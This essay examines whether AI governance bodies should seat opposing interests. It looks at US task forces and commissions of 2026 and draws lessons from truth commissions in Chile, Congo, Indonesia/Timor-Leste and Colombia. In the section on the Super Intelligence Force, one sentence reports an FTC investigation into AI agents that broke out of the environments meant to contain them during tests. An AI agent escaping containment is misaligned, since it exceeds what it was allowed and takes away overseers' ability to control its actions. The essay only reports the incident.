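# Seating adversaries together on bodies that govern powerful AI

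## What it means to seat opponents together, and who sits on AI bodies now

Governments, companies and international organisations hand many questions about artificial intelligence to boards, commissions, councils and task forces. A few of these bodies make binding decisions, but most only advise. Their founders usually pick people who broadly agree with them, or experts with no stake in the outcome. The founders of an opposed-interest body instead deliberately give seats to people or groups with opposing stakes in its decisions. Countries recovering from civil conflict have tried this, as have the organisation that manages internet names and the US agency that regulates campaign finance.

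The choice is easiest to see in the decision whether a company may release a new AI model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that people in AI policy were split until recently over government testing because many thought it incompatible with rapid development. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would evaluate leading models before their public release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes as a sharp reversal. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

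Suppose a board had to vote on releasing one such model. The developer has already paid for the training and earns nothing until release. A software firm that plans to build on the model also wants it soon. A hospital network that expects attackers to use the model wants a few months to repair its systems first. A union whose members do the work that the model automates may want conditions, and a rival developer gains from any delay. All five could accept the same test results and still vote differently.

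### Interests, delegates and votes

Opposed interests differ from opposed beliefs because evidence alone can't reconcile them. Two safety researchers on the same salary may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a good experiment might bring them to agree. But no experiment will make delay profitable for the developer. The two kinds of opposition overlap, since people tend to believe what is profitable for them, but people can also hold views that conflict with their financial interests. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable systems) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, work their own employers are racing to do. Reserving a board seat for "the AI industry" therefore doesn't determine what the person who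 fills it will believe about the danger.

Members also differ in whom they answer to. A delegate speaks for and answers to the group that sent them, while someone who serves in a personal capacity has no duty to follow a sponsor's instructions. Turner Lee (2025), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress on AI "in my individual capacity", so the testimony did not commit Brookings to anything. On the release board, a delegate of the hospitals could promise that hospitals will accept a compromise, but might have to consult them first. A hospital security chief serving in a personal capacity can change their mind on the spot, but the hospitals can then reject the result.

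People with a vote share in the decision, while people given a hearing can only try to persuade those who vote. Much of what is called representation on AI bodies is only a hearing. The Senate AI Working Group heard more than 150 experts, including union and civil rights leaders, before the senators in charge published their policy roadmap in 2024. The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) likewise requested a hearing rather than a seat when it asked the House Democrats' AI commission for "representation from labor in any panels, convenings, or other efforts to solicit input".

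There are arrangements in between. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, imagines AI companies running a self-regulatory organisation that sets safety standards for the industry. Public-interest groups and companies that use AI would advise it. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. They could still only advise, but the companies would face greater consequences for ignoring them.

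### Four ways to fill the seats

An aligned body is one whose members broadly share goals or owe their places to one side. It can move fast because its members argue more about methods than goals. The risk is that none of them has much reason to look for flaws in the body's plans.

A body of independent experts draws on people who know the subject and have no stake in the outcome. The United Nations turned to experts for its scientific panel on AI. Such people are hard to find because so much of the knowledge is held within AI companies. For example, the leaders of the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) task force, which studies the economic effects of AI and other new technologies, are clearly experts, but it would be hard to call them disinterested. They are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and the economist Charles Jones, a Stanford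 professor on leave at Anthropic.

Sortition means choosing members by lot, usually so that they match the population on traits such as age and region. These members owe nothing to a sponsor, but whoever writes the question and the briefing papers still has a good deal of control. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, make this complaint about AI companies' own experiments in public participation, where the company decides which questions the public may consider and whether to act on the answers.

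An opposed-interest body uses its members' conflicting interests as the safeguard instead of appointing disinterested people. A hospital network, for example, will read a developer's test results more suspiciously than a neutral professor would, because it stands to lose if they are wrong.

Real bodies mix these models. The Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting* describes a Washington State task force with members from industry, labour organisations and civil liberties groups alongside technology experts. Their interests conflict on paper, but the state attorney general's office appointed them. An appointer with that much freedom can pick the mildest union official and the most accommodating critic, which is harder to do when groups choose their own delegates.

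### Four measures of a body

Legitimacy is acceptance of a body's right to decide, above all by those who lose from a decision. The losers' behavior is better evidence of it than the winners' praise. For example, a developer whose model the board has blocked may comply, sue, give up its seat or move the release abroad. Surveys of the losing side before and after a ruling also help measure legitimacy.

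Deadlock is failure to reach a decision because no option wins the support that the rules require. Tied votes and missed deadlines are direct evidence of it. Some deadlocks are concealed by an agreement so vague that each side claims victory, and these can be found by checking whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. Whom a deadlock harms, and how much, depends on the default, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. If a company may release its model unless the board objects, a tie allows the release, and the developer needs only enough votes to prevent an objection. If release requires the board's approval, a tie keeps the model off the market and the other side gains the bargaining power. Congress faces the same choice of default in bills to create a federal AI regulator.

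Capture is lasting control of a body by an interest that the body exists to restrain or balance. Financial and employment ties are warning signs. In a January letter to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, the Revolving Door Project (2026) objected that he had picked members of Congress "with close ties to Big Tech" for the party's AI commission. Such ties show that an interest has a means of influencing the body. Showing capture would require a series of decisions that favour the same interest even when the evidence supports deciding against it.

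Decision quality is how accurate, well reasoned or effective a decision proves to be, regardless of who accepts it. Experiments with a known right answer give the clearest evidence, followed by forecasts that can be scored later, court reversals and independent reviews. Release decisions are hard to judge because wrongly clearing a model may lead to a widely reported incident, while the benefit lost by wrongly blocking one leaves little trace. Counting only incidents would therefore make a board that blocked every model look better than it was.

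A board may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it could reach the right answer about a model, and half the industry could still ignore it.

### The case for opposed seats, and the case against

People with something to lose look hardest for mistakes. Cohen and Suzor give a version of this argument from democratic theory, in which open challenge guards against error, exclusion and arbitrary rule. They add that AI companies may fall into "group think" as they mature, and that challenge gives a voice to people the official process left out. But their article is mostly about challenge from outside, by groups that can organise, under separated powers and with independent sources of information. Courts, auditors and journalists can supply much of that without the challengers having a seat. A person's view of the larger dispute depends in part on whether a seat adds something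 that outside pressure cannot.

Seating opponents together might give both sides a say in which facts are collected. A developer runs most of the tests on its own model and knows which ones it skipped. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects that companies left to themselves would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Civil society groups would want to know whether the systems leak sensitive personal information. If neither side can choose the tests alone, each has to accept the other's questions, and neither can later dismiss the results as the opponent's work.

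Supporters also expect people to accept a defeat more readily when they took part in the decision. Nguyen cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, which in Nguyen's view earned its legitimacy through its thousands of members and an independent board with public-interest directors. This is a judgement rather than a measured result. Public-interest directors are also closer to independent experts than to delegates of an opposed group, so the example only partly supports seating opponents.

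However, opponents who hold votes can use them to block decisions. A party that likes the default outcome only has to prevent the others from winning. Where the rules require consensus, members can most easily avoid deadlock by choosing wording that nobody objects to. Cohen and Suzor point out that governments and AI companies all pledge to serve the "public interest", and that the shared phrase hides a lack of agreement about what it requires. They also draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's warning that a consensus may rest on some form of exclusion. Seats tend to go to groups that already have an office and someone to send, and two well-organised opponents can make a deal that harms people who have neither.

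Critics who accept a seat also take a risk. A privacy group that sits beside a developer lends its name to whatever the body produces, and the developer may be the party under scrutiny. Cohen and Suzor cite Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation lets powerholders "claim that all sides were considered" while the status quo remains. If the rules allow it, members who reject some or all of the majority's findings can limit the damage by publishing a minority report. A member can also resign, but that helps only if people notice.

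### Who sits on American AI bodies

The most prominent US bodies of autumn 2026 contain less conflict of interest, in the sense that matters here, than their membership lists suggest.

On 4 October President Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will seek the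 views of consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but these outsiders have no vote.

The Force is an aligned body because one side chose every member, but its members don't all agree. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles working behind the scenes for some oversight. Michael, like the investor David Sacks, is wary of slowing model development and of rules that would protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that people "have different views and that's totally fine", but also that there is "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. Lasting deadlock looks unlikely, because Trump can end any quarrel. That also limits the influence of a losing faction, which doesn't represent a group whose agreement is needed for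 the decision to hold.

The conflict between the Force and the companies is sharper. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group, because AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them during tests. Ferguson now also helps lead the Force, whose job includes coordinating with AI companies. Stan (2026) also reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority or budget.

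The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until mid-February 2027, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, though Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures. The other half of the Force's mandate is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the Force recommends nothing, voluntary reviews and company pledges will remain in place, which suits the members who are wary of regulation.

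California went to independent experts. On 23 September Governor Gavin Newsom named four advisers to work on the recommendations that his recent executive order on AI requires:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter and a former White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems
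- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

The proposals before them include placing independent reviewers inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for the companies' models. None of the four represents a developer, a union or a customer. All four welcome the effort in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), where Hadfield calls the need for independent oversight "urgent". They may well be right, but a developer that dislikes their recommendations could argue that nobody in the group was likely to question that need.

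The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026) is the closest of the three to an opposed-interest body. It was set up by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute, which favours free enterprise, and the Urban Institute, a non-profit research organisation. On 10 September it named 20 commissioners, led by Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former speaker of the House. They include Joshua Bolten, who heads the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America. Those two organisations could easily want opposite things from a policy on layoffs. However, Cummings is the only union leader on the commission, and most of the other members come from research, education, philanthropy and non-profit work. The announcement presents the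 commissioners as people with expertise, which suggests they serve in a personal capacity, and it sets out no voting rule. The commission will hear from workers in general through listening sessions and panels before it publishes a final report in 2027.

The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce describes itself on its website as a "cross-ideological body". This is fair, because the hosts guaranteed a spread of beliefs more firmly than a balance of interests. The site also invites corporate donations. Raimondo is chief executive of RAISE US, a separate non-profit on AI and work whose anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Ryan and another commissioner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, sit on its advisory board, but so does Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. The overlap is a reason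 to watch the commission's advice on what employers and AI companies should pay for, though it is not evidence that anyone controls that advice.

American founders of AI bodies balance political parties more readily than they balance companies and their critics. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, co-chair a task force on AI and employment alongside a co-founder of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the president of the think tank SCSP (2026). Republican and Democratic attorneys general launched another task force in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Warner and Rounds have also proposed a congressional commission on AI and the economy. According to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, the majority leader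 and the speaker would appoint six members of Congress, and the minority leaders would appoint four. Those ten would pick outside experts, and four deputy cabinet secretaries would sit without votes. The bill before the U.S. Congress asks for "consensus legislative recommendations", which invites vague wording if the members disagree.

Zoë Baird, who advised Raimondo at the Commerce Department and earlier ran the Markle Foundation, wants a broader body. On 23 October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. They would work out what the federal government's role should be,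 what developers and deployers should be held responsible for and how to enforce it, how companies, agencies and allies should share information, and which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent.

Baird cites as precedents the commissions that rethought US intelligence after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a Markle task force whose ideas the later commission adopted. They show that a commission can move a government quickly after a shock. They are weaker evidence about seating opponents together, because the institutions under review were public agencies that Congress could reorganise by law, whereas AI developers are private companies with a great deal of money at stake. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, is a precedent closer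 in subject.

Baird hopes for a space where participants "can learn from each other", which suits members who are free to change their minds better than it suits delegates. The article leaves open who would appoint the developers' and the public's representatives, and what majority a recommendation would need. If recommendations had to be unanimous, a single developer could block one until the wording suited it. Under simple majority rule, the developers could lose a vote and would then have to choose whether to accept the report or attack it.

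## Truth commissions that included former enemies

When countries emerging from dictatorship or war set up truth commissions, which are official inquiries into past abuses, they had to decide who would appoint the members and how many of them must agree. Baird's proposal leaves both questions open. Tunamsifu's *Transitional justice and peacebuilding in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* uses a five-part definition by Priscilla Hayner, a leading authority on the subject. A truth commission deals with past events rather than current ones, investigates a pattern of events over a period of time, gathers accounts directly from the people affected, closes after a final report, and has the state's authority. Unlike a court, it can't convict anyone. The commissioners take statements, compare them with whatever records they can get, decide what they believe happened, and recommend reparations and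 reforms.

Nobody has to obey a truth commission's report, so its influence depends on who believes it. Victims' families mostly know already what was done. People who supported the accused side and have spent years denying the crimes are harder to convince, and they may dismiss a report written entirely by their opponents. This is the main reason for giving their side some seats on the commission. The four commissions below did so in different ways.

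| Commission | Who sat | Who chose them | Powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1990–91 | Eight people, among them former officials and opponents of the dictatorship | The president | Voluntary testimony; no rulings on individuals | Unanimous report on 2,279 deaths and disappearances |
| Congo, 2003–07 | 21 people, eight of them for parties to the peace talks | The parties chose the eight, and parliament approved them | Wide mandate, but no founding law for the first year | 84 pages without findings |
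| Indonesia and Timor-Leste, 2005–08 | Ten people, five from each country | The two governments | Voluntary testimony; could recommend amnesties but not trials | Indonesian institutions held responsible; no culprits named |
| Colombia, 2018–22 | 11 people, one of them a retired army officer | An independent selection committee | Voluntary testimony, kept apart from the courts | Long final report, published after the officer resigned |

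### Chile: a president picks from both sides

Patricio Aylwin became president of Chile in March 1990, after more than 16 years of military rule. General Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator, stayed on as commander of the army, and Aylwin could not dismiss him. A 1978 amnesty protected soldiers from punishment for the years in which most of the killing took place. The civilian right and its allies held 25 of the 47 Senate seats, enough to block reforms, as the human rights organisation Americas Watch (1991) explained in *Human Rights and the "Politics of Agreements"*. Aylwin therefore created the truth commission by presidential decree. A parliamentary inquiry might have had stronger powers, but right-wing legislators would have opposed it, according to the historian Camacho Padilla (2004) in *Una Memoria Consensuada*.

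Aylwin wanted people of moral standing from both camps, and later said finding them was the hardest part. His first choice for chair, the conservative politician Francisco Bulnes, declined. So did at least five other people, including a Catholic cardinal and Guillermo Pumpin, a lawyer who had worked with the military government. The Presidencia de la República's *Proyecto de Decreto sobre comisión nacional de derechos humanos* (1990), a confidential draft of the decree, had already listed Pumpin as one of six members. Raúl Rettig, a former senator and firm opponent of the dictatorship, became chair, and Chileans came to call the body the Rettig Commission.

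The commission had eight members, though accounts differ. After signing the decree, Aylwin (1990), in *Discurso de S.E. el Presidente de la República, D. Patricio Aylwin Azócar*, named Rettig and seven others, then introduced the lawyer Jorge Correa separately as secretary. Camacho Padilla lists Correa among the commissioners, which may explain the higher counts.

The political split is harder to settle. Many accounts describe four supporters of Pinochet facing four opponents, but Aylwin did not sort the members into sides and told the country that party politics had played no part in the choice. Their careers give a less tidy picture:

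- Gonzalo Vial, a historian, had been Pinochet's education minister. Ricardo Martín, a former Supreme Court judge, had chaired the military government's own human rights commission and now held an unelected seat in the Senate.
- Rettig had opposed the regime, as had Jaime Castillo, whom it twice forced into exile, and José Zalaquett, whom it expelled and who went on to lead Amnesty International. Mónica Jiménez, a social worker, was close to Aylwin's Christian Democrats.
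- Laura Novoa belonged to no party but worked in a law office with strong links to the right. José Luis Cea was an independent professor of constitutional law.

The commission had two former officials of the Pinochet regime, four people from the other camp, and two members, Novoa and Cea, who are difficult to place. The split was four against four only if both are counted as Pinochet supporters.

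Aylwin chose not to seat serving soldiers or victims. Vial and Martín sympathised with the side under investigation and had worked for it, but the army had not sent them and could not instruct them. All eight served in a personal capacity, and under the decree they were to reach conclusions according to their own judgement and conscience.

### How a former minister changed the rules

Vial made demands before joining. In a letter to Aylwin on 17 April 1990, Vial (1990) argued that the commission should not rule on individual guilt at all. Suppose witnesses accuse a man, who appears and says that two other people can clear him. If the commission invites them and they don't come, it has no power to compel them, so it can't fairly declare the man guilty. The commissioners might also face libel suits from anyone they accused.

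The draft of the same date already barred the commission from acting as a court. The final decree also forbade it to pronounce on the legal responsibility of individuals. This change matched what Vial had asked for, and he took the seat, though others may have pressed for it too. Organised victims' groups disliked the restriction because the courts had failed them for years. Americas Watch thought it appropriate because people accused of a crime have a right to defend themselves before a judge.

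Some of Vial's requests would have protected the old regime, but he also wanted the mandate to cover physical and psychological torture even when the victim survived. Aylwin limited the inquiry to killings and disappearances, along with politically motivated kidnappings and attempts on people's lives by private groups. This left out tens of thousands of Chileans whom the regime had tortured, detained or driven into exile. Aylwin justified the limits by citing the deadline of six to nine months. Torture survivors had to wait until 2003 for a commission of their own, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission* entry on Chile.

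Vial's version was weaker in other respects. It would have let the president decide what to do with the report, whereas the draft decree promised to publish it. Vial also proposed that an absolute majority could approve the report, with any minority votes included in the text. That would have protected members on the regime's side if they were outvoted and stopped them from holding up the report.

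### What the eight agreed on

The commissioners could ask for testimony but not demand it. They worked in private, and from June 1990 they travelled the country to hear relatives of the dead and disappeared, sometimes in municipal buildings that had served as detention centres. They examined about 3,400 cases. Human rights groups supplied their archives, while the armed forces handed over material on soldiers who had been killed but little on anyone else. A few people connected with the military came forward, including Luz Arce, a former collaborator of the DINA, Pinochet's first secret police. Her testimony gave the courts new evidence on many disappearances.

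Aylwin received the report on 8 February 1991. All eight members had approved it, as he stressed in a televised speech in March (Presidencia de la República, *Discurso de S.E. el Presidente de la República al dar a conocer*). They concluded that 2,279 people had died or disappeared as victims of human rights violations or political violence. State agents had killed 1,068 of them and detained another 957 who were never seen again. Private groups acting on political pretexts, in practice the armed left, had killed 90. The remaining 164 were victims of political violence, including soldiers killed during the coup and civilians shot at protests. The commissioners could not reach a conclusion on another 641 cases and asked that someone continue the work. A successor body later raised the total to 3,197. The first figure was too low because the commission lacked time and evidence, and no one has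 shown that members left out victims to reach agreement.

Americas Watch called the commissioners' unanimous report a consensus document that was not weak, although such reports are often bland. The commissioners rejected the regime's main justification, that Chile had been in a state of internal war in September 1973, and found that the armed forces had taken control within days against minimal resistance. They described a secret police that answered in practice to Pinochet alone and had set out to exterminate people it considered politically dangerous. They also criticised the courts for failing to protect detainees. Since they could not name individuals, they named military units and government offices, and well-informed readers knew who had run them.

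Martín's case suggests that a sympathiser who has to look at the evidence can change his mind. Martín had run the dictatorship's human rights commission, but after months of testimony he told a newspaper, "What I know now, I would not have imagined". He also called for the courts to reopen cases. The change was not easy for him, and Camacho Padilla reports that he came close to resigning near the end. A delegate with instructions from the army would have had less freedom to change his mind.

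To reach agreement, the members compromised mainly in the chapters on history, over why the coup happened. They did not compromise on who died and how. Camacho Padilla argues that both camps gave up part of their version of the past, with the larger concessions going to those responsible for the repression. In that account, Aylwin had Vial write the historical background so that it would present the coup as the unavoidable result of a polarised society. Aylwin also had a stake in this, because he had been a leading opponent of the government that the army overthrew. Americas Watch judged the chapter more favourably, noting that it began with the situation in 1973, although the right had wanted an earlier starting point, and that it blamed all political actors for the polarisation.

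### Who accepted the Chilean report

Aylwin told viewers that everyone should accept the findings, partly because several of the people who wrote them had supported the old regime and worked with it. This is the argument for seating adversaries together, and it was tested over the next few weeks.

On 27 March Pinochet declared the army's "fundamental disagreement" with the report and said that the army would not be put on trial for having saved the country. The army accused some commissioners of bias and insisted that there had been an internal war. The navy also rejected the report, in milder terms. The air force commander accepted it, but he had taken over in 1978, after the worst abuses, and so had less to lose. Having Vial and Martín on the commission did not commit the institutions they had served to accepting its report.

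However, Pinochet did not deny any specific crime. According to the Chilean magazine Análisis (1991), the government replied that nobody had disproved the facts and that everyone was free to defend their own view of the causes. *Memorias enfrentadas* (Camacho, 2008), a later study of the reactions, found that critics attacked the interpretations but never refuted a single case. The military's defenders moved from denying the killings to excusing them. This was progress for a commission whose job was to establish facts, though it fell well short of an apology.

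The Supreme Court reacted more angrily than some of the generals, even though Martín had once been a member. On 13 May the Corte Suprema de Chile (1991) called the commission's judgement of the courts passionate, reckless and tendentious, and accused the commissioners of exceeding their powers. The judges' one reasonable complaint was that nobody had given them a hearing before criticising them. Their claim to have done what the law allowed is less persuasive, because Americas Watch counted nearly 9,000 petitions in Santiago on behalf of detainees during the dictatorship, of which the courts accepted about 30.

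The court acted more cooperatively than its language suggested. In April, at Aylwin's request, it had told lower courts to reopen the cases that the commission sent them, including some closed under the amnesty. Few expected many convictions, and justice did come slowly. Universidad Diego Portales' *Que las promesas se vuelvan ciertas* (2024) dates the revival of prosecutions to complaints that victims' relatives filed in 1998. Pinochet's arrest in London that year also weakened suspects' protection. The commission had left prosecutors evidence, but its membership deserves little of the credit for a revival that came seven years later.

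Public opinion is hard to judge because the debate was so short. In a telephone poll of 300 people in Santiago in March, 91% viewed Aylwin's speech positively, but 69% thought the report didn't contain the whole truth. In another poll a month later, 42.5% believed the report helped reconciliation and 39.5% did not. On 1 April, between the two polls, assassins killed Jaime Guzmán, a right-wing senator and former adviser to Pinochet. Politicians on the right said the murder had buried the report. Plans for community meetings and mass editions stalled.

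### Congo: the parties to the war take seats

While Aylwin could choose which of Pinochet's supporters to trust, the parties to a peace deal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo filled the leading seats on its truth commission themselves. The government, rebel groups and other participants in the peace talks signed the deal in December 2002 and then shared power in a transitional government. According to USIP's *Truth Commission* entry on the Congo, the commission had 21 members. Eight of them, who represented the parties to the talks and needed the National Assembly's approval, formed the bureau that led it. The other 13 came from churches, scientific associations, women's organisations and similar groups.

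The peace accord reserved the chair for civil society, and a bishop, Jean-Luc Kuye Ndondo, held it, so not all of the eight spoke for armed factions. But critics objected that some commissioners had informal ties to people implicated in the crimes. The International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ) goes further, saying that seats went to representatives of warring factions, some of them implicated in abuses themselves. Vial, in Chile, had worked for a government whose agents had committed crimes, whereas some of the Congolese members could expect an honest inquiry to reach their own leaders, and perhaps themselves.

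The commission was supposed to examine political crimes and human rights violations from independence in 1960 until the peace deal. It took no statements from victims and held no hearings, and Tunamsifu writes that it opened no enquiries. Its 84-page final report, which went to parliament in February 2007, made general recommendations but contained no findings. The commissioners asked for foreign money and proposed a public awareness campaign to prepare for a future truth commission. USIP's researchers could not get a copy of the report.

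The commissioners explained that political tension was threatening the elections, so they had turned to mediation and to "activities to calm people's spirits". The war partly supports this explanation. Laurent Nkunda, a general from one of the rebel groups that had signed the deal, refused a post in the new national army and began a fresh rebellion in 2004. Fighting continued in the east throughout the commission's life, and witnesses there would have taken a serious risk by talking. Tunamsifu concludes that any new commission should wait until the conflict is over. But danger in the east doesn't explain why the commissioners held no hearings anywhere and wrote up no episodes from the 1960s, since their mandate covered the whole country and went back more than 40 years.

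The late mandate is a weaker excuse. The commission started work in July 2003 but lost a year because the law that defined its task did not take effect until 30 July 2004. The peace accord allowed it to exist only until the transition ended with a presidential election. It still had more than two years left, while Chile's commissioners finished in nine months. The Chileans had an easier job because they had a shorter period to cover, a country at peace and large archives that human rights groups had built under the dictatorship. These differences could explain a thin report, but not an empty one.

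The commission was also short of money and had to compete with other transitional bodies for funds and staff. However, the UN peacekeeping mission said it would support the commission only if there were enough guarantees of its independence from the executive, which the factions ran together. The way the peace deal distributed power, including the seats on the commission, may therefore have caused at least part of the shortage.

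Laura Davis, an analyst whom ICTJ quotes, thinks the presence of the belligerents and the lack of public involvement undermined the commission "from the start". The members' incentives support this view. If the commission produced nothing, nobody lost a post in the new government or army, so members tied to the factions could protect those posts by letting time pass, without winning an argument or casting a vote. ICTJ also reports that the people choosing commissioners cared more about sharing out offices than about competence.

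The evidence that the faction seats harmed the commission is circumstantial, because it rests on ties and incentives rather than any recorded decision to stop an inquiry. The effect of the seats is also hard to separate from that of the war, since the factions could demand seats precisely because they could resume fighting. Most plausibly, the war would have damaged any commission, and this one also lacked leaders who wanted to do what was still possible.

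### Indonesia and Timor-Leste: two governments share a commission

The Commission of Truth and Friendship did not stay silent about the 1999 violence in East Timor, even though the accused had seats on it. Indonesia had occupied East Timor for 24 years when the Timorese voted for independence on 30 August 1999. Militias backed by Indonesia killed more than a thousand people around the vote, burned much of the territory and drove most of the population from their homes. In 2005 the governments of Indonesia and the new state of Timor-Leste set up the commission together to establish what had happened.

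The Indonesia–Timor-Leste Commission of Truth and Friendship had ten members, and each government picked five. Indonesia's members included Agus Widjojo, a retired general, and Timor-Leste's included Aniceto Guterres, who had chaired his country's earlier truth commission. Indonesia had therefore chosen half of the body investigating it, and Timor-Leste badly wanted good relations with its much larger neighbour. The commission could not recommend prosecutions. Because it could recommend amnesties, even for people who had committed very serious crimes, the United Nations refused to let its staff testify. Human rights groups widely expected a whitewash, and their fears grew when senior Indonesian officers gave their versions of events at public hearings with little challenge from the commissioners.

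The final report, *Per Memoriam Ad Spem*, came as a surprise in July 2008. The commissioners agreed that crimes against humanity had taken place, including murder, rape, torture and the forced removal of civilians. They found that pro-Indonesian militias had committed most of these crimes, and that the Indonesian army, police and civilian authorities bore institutional responsibility because they had given the militias money, weapons and other support. They also held pro-independence groups responsible for illegal detentions and recommended no amnesties. The Indonesian president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, accepted the report and expressed regret.

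Two features of the mandate probably made this possible. The governments had told the commission to begin by reviewing the records of four earlier inquiries and court processes, two from each country. Indonesia's own human rights investigators had already documented the army's role with the militias in 2000, so the Indonesian commissioners would have had to contradict their compatriots to deny it. The Congolese commissioners had no such agreed evidence to start from. The mandate also focused on institutions, so an Indonesian member could sign a finding against the army as a whole without sending any particular general to prison.

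Critics saw the main defect of the 2008 report by the Indonesia–Timor-Leste Commission of Truth and Friendship as its failure to name culprits, although UN-backed prosecutors in Timor-Leste had already indicted senior Indonesian officers by name. They also complained that it read as a compromise, with blunt findings about the army next to softer passages on shared responsibility and the need to look forward. That complaint is fair, but a compromise can still change what a government admits. Before the report, Indonesian officials had tended to describe the violence of 1999 as a clash between Timorese factions. The report, which Indonesia's own appointees approved, attributed much of it to Indonesian institutions. Victims gained much less, since the trials they wanted did not follow and both governments were slow to act on the recommendations.

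### Colombia: one retired officer among eleven

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement ended the war between the state and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, and provided for a truth commission. An independent committee selected the 11 commissioners, and neither side received seats of its own. Francisco de Roux, a Jesuit priest, led the commission. Only one commissioner, the retired army major Carlos Ospina, had a military background.

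Ospina, a former major, resigned in 2022, weeks before the commission published its final report. Ospina objected that colleagues were treating the armed forces unfairly, giving too little weight to the military's account of the war and too little room to Ospina's own contributions. The commission regretted the resignation but rejected the criticism, replying that it had listened to members of the armed forces as well as victims and that Ospina had been able to take part in its discussions like any other member.

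Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the private discussions. The commission did have other ways to hear from the military. A paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, covers the armed forces' part in the commission's four years of work, including their contributions and the tensions that arose. It also states that soldiers and officers had been seriously involved in human rights violations, and that the ordinary courts had tried some of them for colluding with illegal armed groups, especially paramilitaries. A report that satisfied the military on every point would therefore have been inaccurate. In its published report, the commission attributed about 45% of the killings between 1985 and 2018 to paramilitaries, 21% to the FARC and 12% to state agents.

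A lone opponent who has served in an army knows how orders are passed down and which records exist, can persuade wary officers to give interviews, and can spot a mistake that would embarrass everyone later. But one member out of 11 can't block a chapter, and when the other ten disagree, it is hard to know whether they have considered an objection or just waited for the member to give up. Leaving is the strongest protest available, as privacy groups also found when they walked out of talks with industry, but it works only once and removes the last internal critic while colleagues are finishing the text. It also gave opponents of the report the argument that the one person who might have spoken for the soldiers had refused to sign.

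In Chile, Vial and Martín had an ally in each other, and two other members did not clearly belong to either camp. The Chilean commissioners also had a narrower task. Opponents can check whether a man died in a particular barracks, and they may have to agree on the evidence. The Colombian commissioners had to explain the causes and patterns of a war that had lasted for decades, and people can accept every recorded death in such a war and still disagree about what it meant. The Chileans faced the same difficulty in explaining the origins of the coup, but that subject took up much less of their report.

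### What separates the four

The clearest difference is between seating a side's sympathisers and seating the parties under investigation. Sympathisers have beliefs and a reputation at stake, while parties under investigation may lose office, money or liberty. On the imaginary board that decides whether to release an AI model, a retired technology executive who distrusts regulation would be a sympathiser, and a delegate of the company whose model is being tested would be a party. The executive could sign a finding that blocked the release and go home, but the delegate would have to return to the company that had just lost its launch.

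This distinction doesn't explain every case, because Indonesia was a party and its appointees signed anyway. They signed in peacetime, when much of the evidence had already been collected and the result put no individual in danger. The Congolese factions had none of these reasons to cooperate, and they benefited from delay. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that giving a party a seat is far more dangerous to an inquiry when inaction protects that party.

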